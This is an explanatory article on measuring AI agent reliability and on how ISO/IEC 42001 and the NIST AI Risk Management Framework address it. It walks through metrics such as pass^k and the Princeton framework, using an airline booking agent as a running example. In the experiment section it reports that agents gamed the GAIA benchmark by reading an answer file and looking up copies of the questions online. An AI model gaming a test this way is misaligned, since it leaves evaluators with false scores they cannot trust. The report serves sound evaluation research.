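# How AI reliability requirements map onto ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

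## The three kinds of document and what each is for

The reliability of an AI system is its ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers treat it as measurable. Organisations that build or use AI also have to manage it, and many use two documents to do so. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide to handling AI risk. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes these two and the European Union's AI Act as the main reference points for any organisation that works across jurisdictions.

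ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework are two different kinds of document, and neither contains a test of an AI system. Engineers use a third kind to measure reliability.

A reliability framework defines properties and measurements for judging how dependably a system performs. A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation's policies, processes and records, not its products. A risk framework is a method for working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it.

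An airline might let passengers' bookings be changed by an AI agent, which is an AI system that can take actions through tools as well as produce text. Engineers using a reliability framework would give the agent the same rebooking request many times, in different wordings, and count how often it changed the right flight. The results would measure that agent's reliability under those conditions.

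An auditor working from a management-system standard would instead ask who approved the agent's release, whether the airline's own rules required a test first, whether anyone kept the result, and who is responsible for finding the cause when passengers complain. The file may well include the engineers' figures, but the auditor's finding would be about the airline.

The airline's staff would start a risk framework by listing the harms the agent could cause. It might strand a family by moving only one of their four tickets, or charge a card twice. Staff would judge how likely and how serious each harm is, then decide what to do about it. They might require a person's approval above a certain fare, or bar the agent from handling group bookings.

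The three kinds of document partly overlap. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment, and part of the AI RMF covers how an organisation governs itself. But an organisation can answer one question well and another badly. The airline, for example, can have perfect records and an agent that often picks the wrong flight.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the standard together. Their members are national standards bodies from around the world, which take part through technical committees. The committee for this standard was the joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, whose secretariat the American National Standards Institute runs. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), was open for voting from 6 October to 1 December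 2023, and IEC (2023) gives 18 December as the publication date.

The existence of ISO/IEC 42001 does not legally oblige an organisation to adopt it. The text became a European standard in 2026, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition. Its adoption as a European standard does not by itself give it any force under the AI Act.

The standard covers management systems. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the published text, defines a management system as the interacting elements of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. These elements include structure, roles, planning and operation. Organisations of any size can apply the standard if they provide or use products or services that contain AI, so both the airline and the company that built its agent can use it. Danish Standards, Denmark's standards body,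 describes the standard on its page *ISO/IEC 42001* as a way of managing AI risks and opportunities across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause numbers and titles as ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, the one for information security, so a company that already runs a management system based on either can extend it to AI. ISO calls this shared layout the "harmonized structure". The term is unrelated to "harmonised standards" in EU law, which create a legal presumption of compliance.

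Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which take up only about twelve of the document's 51 pages.

| Clause | Title | What the organisation does | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organization | Settles what the management system covers and whose expectations count | Groundwork |
| 5 | Leadership | Issues an AI policy and assigns responsibilities | Groundwork |
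| 6 | Planning | Assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, sets objectives | Plan |
| 7 | Support | Provides resources, competent staff and documents | Do |
| 8 | Operation | Carries out the plans and the assessments | Do |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitors, measures, audits itself, reviews the results | Check |
| 10 | Improvement | Corrects failures to meet requirements and removes their causes | Act |

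The last column refers to the plan-do-check-act cycle, which ISO's management standards share. The sorting here follows the scheme in ISO 9001. An organisation plans what it will do about its AI, does it, checks the results, acts on what it found, and begins again. Following the cycle means that somebody reviews the results and responds to them, but the cycle doesn't set how good the results must be in any round.

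Four annexes follow the clauses. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine control objectives, by Dhiman's count. A control is a measure, such as a required test before release, that an organisation adopts to treat a risk. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls and, at 25 pages, takes up about half the document. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D covers use in particular sectors.

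An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A, even though the standard labels the annex "normative", ISO's word for text that forms part of the requirements. The organisation must compare the controls it has chosen with the list, to make sure it has missed nothing it needs. It may leave controls out or add its own. It records the result, with its reasons for including or excluding controls, in a Statement of Applicability. Two certified airlines can therefore run different sets of controls. In a note to the definition of a control, ISO/IEC warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so adopting a control does not show that it has changed the risk.

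### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI RMF is eleven months older than ISO/IEC 42001. Congress directed its creation in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. According to NIST's introductory page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to the work over 18 months. NIST published a concept paper and two drafts for comment before the release.

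NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the AI RMF as voluntary and not specific to any sector or use, and NIST offers no certificate for following it. Still, Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI Act went further by recognising both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, though the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

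The framework has two parts. The second, which NIST calls the Core, sets out the work under four functions:

- Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and habits of the organisation as a whole.
- Map establishes what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect, and so which risks it brings.
- Measure is the testing and tracking of those risks.
- Manage is deciding which risks matter most and acting on them.

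Govern applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management. An organisation can apply the other three functions to a particular system at a particular stage of its life, so the AI RMF applies more directly to the airline's agent than most of ISO/IEC 42001 does. NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories. Each subcategory, such as Measure 2.5, describes a single outcome, and the organisation chooses how to achieve it. A companion Playbook suggests actions.

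Reliability appears in the first part, where NIST names seven characteristics that make an AI system trustworthy. One is that the system is "valid and reliable". The other six are safety; security, together with resilience; accountability, together with transparency; being possible to explain and interpret; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows it as the base for the other six. "Valid" roughly means that the system does the job its users need done.

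Reliability is necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient. If the airline's agent often changes the wrong booking, privacy protection and clear explanations can't make it trustworthy. But an agent that always changes the right booking may still leak passengers' data. NIST adds that an organisation has to balance the characteristics against one another according to how it uses the system, so even the required level of reliability isn't fixed.

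NIST has added to the framework since 2023 without replacing it. A profile is a companion document that applies the AI RMF to one technology or sector. The first, for generative AI, came out in July 2024 and covers twelve areas of risk, with more than two hundred suggested actions. NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026, according to the framework's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Version 1.0 is also under revision. The White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those subjects bears directly on reliability, but the revision may go beyond these removals.

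### "Super intelligence" in US documents

In recent NIST titles, "super intelligence", or SI, means artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells executive-branch agencies to use the new term in place of the old one. As Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order's term covers whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The airline's booking agent and a spam filter both meet that definition. The technology industry usually uses the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's.

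The change is incomplete because the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, so the two terms may not stay equivalent.

NIST uses both names. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announces a report on a workshop held the previous May, months before the order. The "SI incidents" are cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, has the new title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

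### Following both documents

An organisation can make three kinds of claim about such documents and rules. Certification means an independent body has audited the organisation against a standard and issued a certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Self-declared alignment is an organisation's own statement that it follows a document, and it needs no outside check. Legal compliance means meeting the duties a law imposes, such as those the EU's AI Act places on providers and deployers of AI systems, whether or not they hold a certificate.

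An organisation can use both documents at once, and their texts rather encourage it. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids prescribing how to run processes such as risk management, and allows an organisation to use "generally accepted frameworks" for them. A note in Clause 4 refers readers to the AI RMF on how the roles of developer, operator and user relate to a system's life cycle. NIST, in turn, adapted its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard on which ISO/IEC 42001 also relies.

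The documents are compatible, but they are not interchangeable. Consultants and standards bodies publish crosswalks, tables that pair items in one document with related items in another. Dhiman objects that these tables tend to obscure differences in legal status, subject and the concept of risk. Dhiman's proposed remedy, a unified taxonomy, has not yet had a long field trial, but the objection does not depend on it and can be checked against the documents. The difference in subject matters most for reliability, because a crosswalk can pair a requirement on an organisation with an outcome for a system as though they were the same thing.

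ISO/IEC 42001 uses "performance" for both the results of using AI systems and the results of the management system, which makes the two easy to confuse. A company that reports good "performance" under the standard may be talking about its audits or about its agent. ISO/IEC says a conforming organisation can produce "evidence of its responsibility and accountability" in its role with respect to AI systems. This evidence is useful, but it is about people and procedures. The AI RMF treats reliability as the base of trustworthiness, but an organisation can declare itself aligned with the framework without showing anyone a measurement.

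A customer, a regulator or a passenger usually wants to know whether the system will work. If an organisation follows both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, what can they conclude about how its systems will perform?

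## What reliability means and how it is measured in AI agents

Reliability usually means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI RMF, uses this definition. NIST took it from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary numbered TS 5723 that gathers terms from older standards. ISO/IEC has two entries for reliability because it kept more than one definition where technical fields differ. The one NIST chose is almost word for word the definition in the IEC's engineering vocabulary.

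### The four parts of the definition

The phrase "as required" refers to requirements that somebody else has to set. The airline might require its booking agent to move the flight the passenger names, within the fare rules, after checking the passenger's identity. If the airline forgets to include the identity check, an agent that changes a passenger's booking for a stranger is still performing as required.

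It is easy to tell whether a pump has run "without failure", because a failed pump stops, but an agent can fail while appearing to succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. He learned of the mistake when the airline refused him the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

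An agent can also reach the right result by a forbidden method, and engineers have not agreed on how to count that. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. They also count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person. A test that checks only final answers would pass the first case and fail the second.

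The *reliability* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, allows the "given time" to be expressed as calendar time, operating cycles or distance, provided the unit is clear. Conversations or tool calls suit the booking agent better than days, because a day without use provides no evidence of reliability. Twelve wrong bookings in a month would be terrible if the agent handled a hundred requests but very good if it handled a million. Pan and colleagues complain that organisations rarely record how much a system is used, so their incident counts can't be converted into rates.

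According to the IEC's notes, "given conditions" include the mode of operation, stress level, environment and maintenance. For an agent, they would also include the model version, instructions, tools and users. Pan and colleagues warn that if a team changes any of these, the old evidence may no longer hold, and the team has to document the change and retest whatever it affects.

### Reliability and its neighbours

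ISO/IEC and NIST define several other properties that people easily confuse with reliability. The booking agent could have any of them and still be unreliable, or lack one and still be reliable.

| Property | Meaning | How it can part from reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close results are to the true values | The agent quotes 95% of fares correctly in a test, but may not get through a day without a wrong one |
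| Validity | The system meets the requirements of a particular intended use, on objective evidence | The agent never fails at domestic rebookings, but the airline bought it for international ones |
| Robustness | The system keeps its level of performance in varied circumstances | The agent is dependable in English, its stated condition, and breaks down in Portuguese |
| Availability | Authorised users can reach and use the system on demand | The agent answers at any hour and changes the wrong flight |
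| Safety | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The agent refuses every request, which endangers nobody and helps nobody |

Availability depends partly on reliability. IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, describes availability as depending on how often a system fails and how quickly it returns to service. An agent that crashes every hour and restarts within a second therefore has high availability but poor reliability.

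According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, a reliability assessment estimates failure-free operation over a period in a specific context, and does not determine whether an output is factually correct, fair, safe or robust. This is a useful warning against reading too much into a reliability figure, but it fits awkwardly with "as required", because the requirements may include correctness. A wrong fare is a failure if the airline requires correct fares, but not if it requires only that the agent return some fare within two seconds. The same reliability figure from two airlines could therefore measure different things.

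### The classical formula and where agents break it

The IEC also defines reliability as a number. In Electropedia's *reliability* entry for the measure, it is the probability of performing as required over a time interval, under given conditions. Engineers write it R(t) when the interval starts at zero. The simplest formula for it appears in NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the agency's statistics handbook:

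R(t) = exp(−λt)

Here λ is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of time. If the booking agent fails on average once in 100 conversations, λ is 0.01 per conversation and the mean time to failure, 1/λ, is 100 conversations. The agent's chance of getting through the next 10 conversations without a failure is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. Its chance of getting through 100 is exp(−1), or about 37%, so it is more likely than not to fail before reaching its mean time to failure.

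The formula holds only if the failure rate is constant. IEEE's *Exponential distribution* describes the consequence as "memoryless" behaviour: a system that has already run for a year is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Parts that wear out violate this. Software doesn't wear out, but an agent violates the assumption in other ways:

- Its failure rate changes. A supplier updates the model, or the airline rewrites its fare rules. The rate can even climb within one conversation. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat became erratic in long exchanges, and Microsoft capped their length. Had the failures been memoryless, a cap would not have lowered the rate per message.
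- Its failure rate differs between requests. Suppose all of the agent's failures occur on bookings that include an infant. The formula gives every passenger the same 99% chance, when families with infants may have almost none and everyone else is nearly certain of success.
- Its failures are not independent. The airline might have a second copy of the model check the first, then multiply two failure rates of 1% and expect one error in 10,000. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes that multiplication invalid.

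The classical approach depends on an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues raise the more basic objection that agents built on language models have none of these yet.

Some AI systems fail roughly at random, and a team with good records can check whether theirs does. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, moments when a test car left autonomous mode, from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Their model let each company's failure rate per mile drift steadily from month to month but otherwise assumed that failures occurred at random. If that assumption holds, the measure of scatter around the trend should be near 1. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI, whose monthly counts varied far more than chance would explain. Extra scatter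 makes a trend less certain. Waymo's cars seemed to be improving slightly under the original model, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra scatter, they could no longer distinguish the improvement from zero.

### Three agents under the definition

A booking agent that always moved the return flight when a passenger asked to move the outward one would be perfectly repeatable, but unreliable by the definition, since it would never do what the airline requires. Some agents do fail the same tasks every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted one group of 18 tasks three times each and never got any of them fully right. An engineer who finds a fault like this can at least correct it or keep the agent away from those requests.

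An erratic agent gets 90% of requests right, but it fails on different requests from day to day. Its reliability is 90% over one conversation and about 12% over 20 conversations (0.9 to the twentieth power). The airline can't prevent the errors by blocking one kind of request, so it must check everything or accept them.

A third agent handles 9,999 requests in 10,000 correctly but cancels every booking on the aircraft on the remaining one. It has a 99% chance of getting through 100 requests without a failure. By the standard definition it is far more reliable than the other two, because the definition counts failures without weighing their severity. NIST adds that measurements should consider that certain failures cause greater harm, but this isn't part of the definition. An airline that wants to rule out this agent needs a separate measure of severity.

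### Counting only repeated success: pass^k

There is a direct test for the erratic agent: run the same task several times and see how often every run succeeds. This measure goes by the name pass^k, where k is the number of runs that must all succeed. *WRIT* (2026), which credits it to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues, gives the usual estimate. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, pass^k for that task is

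C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The tester then averages over all the tasks. A task that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs has ten possible pairs of runs, and in six of them both runs succeeded, so its pass^2 is 0.6.

An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep the one that works. It suits passengers less well, because each usually gets only one attempt and the agent needs to succeed for every passenger.

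The two measures can differ widely. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested each model twenty times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success (58.3%) and second on pass^20 (46.9%).

Even these figures are slightly high. The researchers estimated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts still scores 0.36. This method gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, although it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) on all twenty attempts.

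### The Princeton framework

pass^k would catch the erratic agent, but not the one that cancels a planeload of bookings. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, presented a broader framework at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries judge their systems and found four recurring concerns:

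- Consistency: does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions?
- Robustness: does it keep working when conditions change?
- Predictability: can it tell when it is likely to fail?
- Safety: how bad are the consequences when it does fail?

The group treats all four properties as dimensions of reliability. This is broader than the term's meaning in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, where robustness and safety are separate properties. The group describes its framework as a "working operationalization", a set of measurements that people can use now, rather than a new definition. It leaves out availability and ease of repair, which depend more on the servers than on the agent's behaviour. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, Pan and colleagues would add two dimensions: recoverability, which covers stopping and undoing a failure, and governability,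 which covers auditing and constraining the agent over time.

The four dimensions contain twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Actions chosen | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
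| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that one would have to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, with a cap of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
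| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
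| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it does break one |

Calibration differs from discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% that need checking.

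For example, an agent that tries three tasks five times each and succeeds in 5, 4 and 2 of the runs has success rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, with a mean of 73%. Outcome consistency for each task is (2 × success rate − 1)², which gives 1, 0.36 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.47. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which members of the group submitted to NIST, describes an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. It would score 0.04 on that task, the lowest score possible with five runs.

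Early versions of the paper had an error in this calculation. The formula used a measure of spread that statisticians inflate slightly when estimating a whole population from a sample, so every task with a mixed record scored below zero, and the software raised those scores to zero. The three tasks above would have scored 1, 0 and 0, for a mean of 0.33. Four readers spotted the error and the group corrected it for the conference version, but Princeton University's *Methodology* page still shows the old formula. Outcome-consistency figures from the first preprint, which covered 14 models, are therefore too low.

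The corrected metric is symmetrical, so a task that passes once in five runs scores 0.36, the same as one that passes four times. A task that always fails scores a perfect 1, as would the agent that always moves the wrong flight. This follows from the group's aim of measuring reliability separately from accuracy, but it means that nobody should read the consistency score without the accuracy beside it. Five runs is also a small sample. An agent that succeeds half the time at random has a true consistency of zero, but it would score 0.2 on average over five runs, because chance alone often produces lopsided results.

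The group averages consistency, predictability and robustness to get an overall score. Consistency is the average of three components: outcome, actions and resources. The two action metrics together count as one component. Predictability is the Brier score alone, because it already reflects both calibration and discrimination. Robustness is the average of its three ratios.

### Why safety stays out of the average

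The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, each time with the maximum harm, scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If this agent scored 0.80 on each of the other dimensions, adding safety to the average would raise its overall result to about 0.85, even though it causes the maximum harm in one task out of a hundred. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety on its own and treat any decline in it as a hard limit on deployment.

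Separate reporting does not fix a weakness in the score itself. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25, so an agent that commits one in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. Four minor violations therefore lower the score as much as one catastrophic violation. The severity scale is also coarse. Violations that a judge rates between 5.5 and 8 out of 10 all count as 0.5, and the judge's instructions put the exposure of personal data mostly in that range. An airline would do better to examine the two safety metrics separately and read the worst cases one by one.

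### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and it accepts only exact answers. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings, and the software compares the final database with the correct one. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

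Each agent did every task five times. The group set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever the supplier allowed it. Then it varied the conditions:

- GPT-4o wrote five rephrasings of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments of real users.
- A fault injector intercepted the agents' calls to tools and, with a probability of 20%, simulated a timeout, a server error or another breakdown.
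- The testers renamed data fields and changed the formats of dates and times.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the logs for rule violations and judged how serious they were.

The fault test is milder than the 20% figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the injector retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of all calls reach the agent as lasting failures.

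While preparing the final version, the group also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. Agents had access to a file with the correct answers, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the questions. The group fixed all three problems.

### What the group found

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On the project's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this difference comes from the scales. An agent that fails five tasks in six still scores 0.69 on reliability, so that score has much less room to rise.

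Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents choose similar types of action from run to run (0.77 to 0.90) but vary the order more (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to approach a task. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency (0.80), presumably because it fails the same tasks every time.

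On robustness, eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 for handling faults, though this is less impressive because few faults reached them. Changes to data formats also have little effect on most agents. Rephrasing affects them more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96, and on GAIA several models lose considerable accuracy when a question is reworded. The group's explanation is that a customer-service task leaves only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads an open question may start an entirely different search.

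Predictability varies most. Calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 and has clearly improved in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On τ-bench, most models' confidence scores did not usefully distinguish the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline would therefore gain little from having its agent hand over cases when its confidence is low.

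The newest models break far fewer safety rules. Compliance scores range from 0.67 to 0.99 across the 15 agents. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation on τ-bench. One agent broke a rule in roughly 1% of tasks, yet its overall safety score rounds to 1.00, which shows how an average can hide rare violations.

These results rest on limited evidence. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, and the group ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged safety. The group also concedes that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use, where a higher setting sometimes gives better answers.

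### Results on newer models

The newest models on the Princeton dashboard date from May 2026. Later studies cover newer models but measure only repeated success, not the twelve metrics.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests agents on programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. GPT-6 Astra was more dependable despite its lower average, earning full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most between runs, but its overall score varied the least because the variations cancelled out across tasks. Any average can hide an agent's inconsistency in this way.

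*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) consists of prompts that the best models nearly always answer correctly, in 136 groups of four variations. On the strict score, a model gets credit for a group only if it succeeds in all 16 runs, four for each variation. The top five of 18 models succeed in 96% to 98% of single runs. The share of groups a model solves in at least one run exceeds the share it solves in all 16 by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

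If failures fell at random, a model with 98% success would complete all 16 runs about 72% of the time (0.98^16 ≈ 0.72). The best model does so for about 92% of groups, so its failures must cluster on a few prompts. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model always fails and half from those it sometimes passes. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, because a team can find a consistent failure with one test but may miss a sporadic one even after several.

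All these scores are estimates from a limited number of runs, so small differences between models may be noise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives exact formulas for the sampling variance of pass@k and pass^k, which testers can use to add error bars to their scores.

### Is a separate measure of reliability needed?

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that capability makes reliability redundant, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can be fully confident without ever being wrong. They accept this for a perfect model, but reply that no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can differ in important ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its owner can exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each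 time.

This reply understates how much the group's own dashboard supports the objection. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest overall reliability scores, and the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88. The Brier score partly explains this. An agent that always claims full confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so a third of the overall reliability score can rise with accuracy even if the agent is no better at recognizing when it is likely to be wrong.

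The individual metrics support the group better than the overall score does. Three agents on the dashboard have similar accuracies, between 49.9% and 52.8%, but their outcome consistency is 0.67, 0.55 and 0.73. The comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests the same for stronger models. The objection is therefore fairly strong against the single overall score but weak against the separate metrics, and an airline would need the separate metrics anyway.

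In *New Paper*, an article on the first version of their group's study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider a softer form of the objection, that if an agent is right 99% of the time, perhaps people can live with unpredictable errors in the other 1%. They think people can't, at least for agents that act alone where the stakes are high. The answer depends on how much failure a given use can tolerate, which reliability metrics can't determine.

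The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but useless, and an agent that can take several routes to a solution may cope better when one is blocked. The group replies that users can weight each dimension to suit their purpose, or leave it out. This is sensible, and the standard definition already allows for it, because a tool that repeats itself isn't performing as required when the requirement is variety.

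But the same freedom lets a supplier drop whichever dimension makes its product look bad. A company can guard against that by fixing the weights before it sees any results, much as the group chose its metrics before running the experiments. The company also has to know which kinds of variation matter. The booking agent can look up seats and fares in either order without affecting passengers, but it must always check a passenger's identity before it opens the booking. The metric for the order of actions treats both kinds of variation alike, so the airline has to write the identity check down as a rule and test for it separately.

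## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires on reliability

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum level of reliability. It requires an organisation to decide what its AI systems have to do, assess the risk that they will fail, and choose controls against that risk. If an airline wants its booking agent to issue correct refunds, the standard can help ensure that someone defines "correct" and tests for it, but only if the airline includes refunds in its management system.

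### Binding text, guidance and information

Clauses 4 to 10 are the binding part of ISO/IEC 42001 and use the verb "shall". Annex A also uses "shall", but it binds an organisation only to the controls in its own Statement of Applicability. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to implement those controls and monitor whether they work.

Annex B is labelled "normative", like Annex A, but almost all its verbs are "should" or "can". An organisation must consider this guidance when it implements a control, but it may then change the guidance or use its own method without giving reasons in the Statement of Applicability. Annexes C and D are informative and contain no requirements.

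The first edition, from 2023, is still current. The European edition has the same IEC text, and India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), is also identical to the international one. Apart from a passing mention of reliability in the definition of information security, the text names the two properties only in its annexes:

| Part | Status | Reliability | Robustness |
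|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4–10 | Binding | Absent | Absent |
| Annex A | Binding for the controls an organisation adopts | Absent | Absent |
| Annex B | Guidance | A possible basis for test plans, a possible objective, and a limitation to document | A possible objective and a limitation to document, with a pointer to further reading on neural networks |
| Annex C | Information | Absent | A possible objective, which poor data can undermine |
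| Annex D | Information | Absent | Absent |

Clause 6.2 requires an organisation to set AI objectives, and a note there refers readers to Annex C, which lists eleven examples. These include robustness, safety and maintainability, but not reliability, so an organisation that copied its objectives from the list would leave reliability out. The annex also describes robustness rather narrowly, as comparable performance on new data and on data from training or typical operation.

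Reliability therefore becomes binding only through the organisation's own documents, such as an objective, a system requirement or a limit on acceptable risk. NIST's crosswalk, which is based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, is consistent with this reading. It maps the AI RMF outcome that a system be "valid and reliable" to four items, all from Annex B.

### One requirement from context to release

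Suppose the airline wants to manage a single requirement, that the agent must issue correct refunds. These are the steps that lead to its release:

| Step | What must exist | Who decides the content | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (4.1–4.3) | Decisions on the airline's role, the agent's purpose and whose requirements count, and a written scope | The airline | The scope, and an explanation of how it treats passengers' refund rights |
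| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | A documented process, criteria for acceptable risk, and results | The airline | The rating for wrong refunds and the evidence behind it |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | A process and a documented result | The airline, taking account of local law and circumstances | The effects on passengers, and signs that the risk assessors considered them |
| Risk treatment (6.1.3) | A Statement of Applicability, a treatment plan and an approval | The airline, with approval from managers it designates | All three documents |
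| Requirements (A.6.2.2) | Documented requirements for the agent | The airline or its supplier | The entry on refunds |
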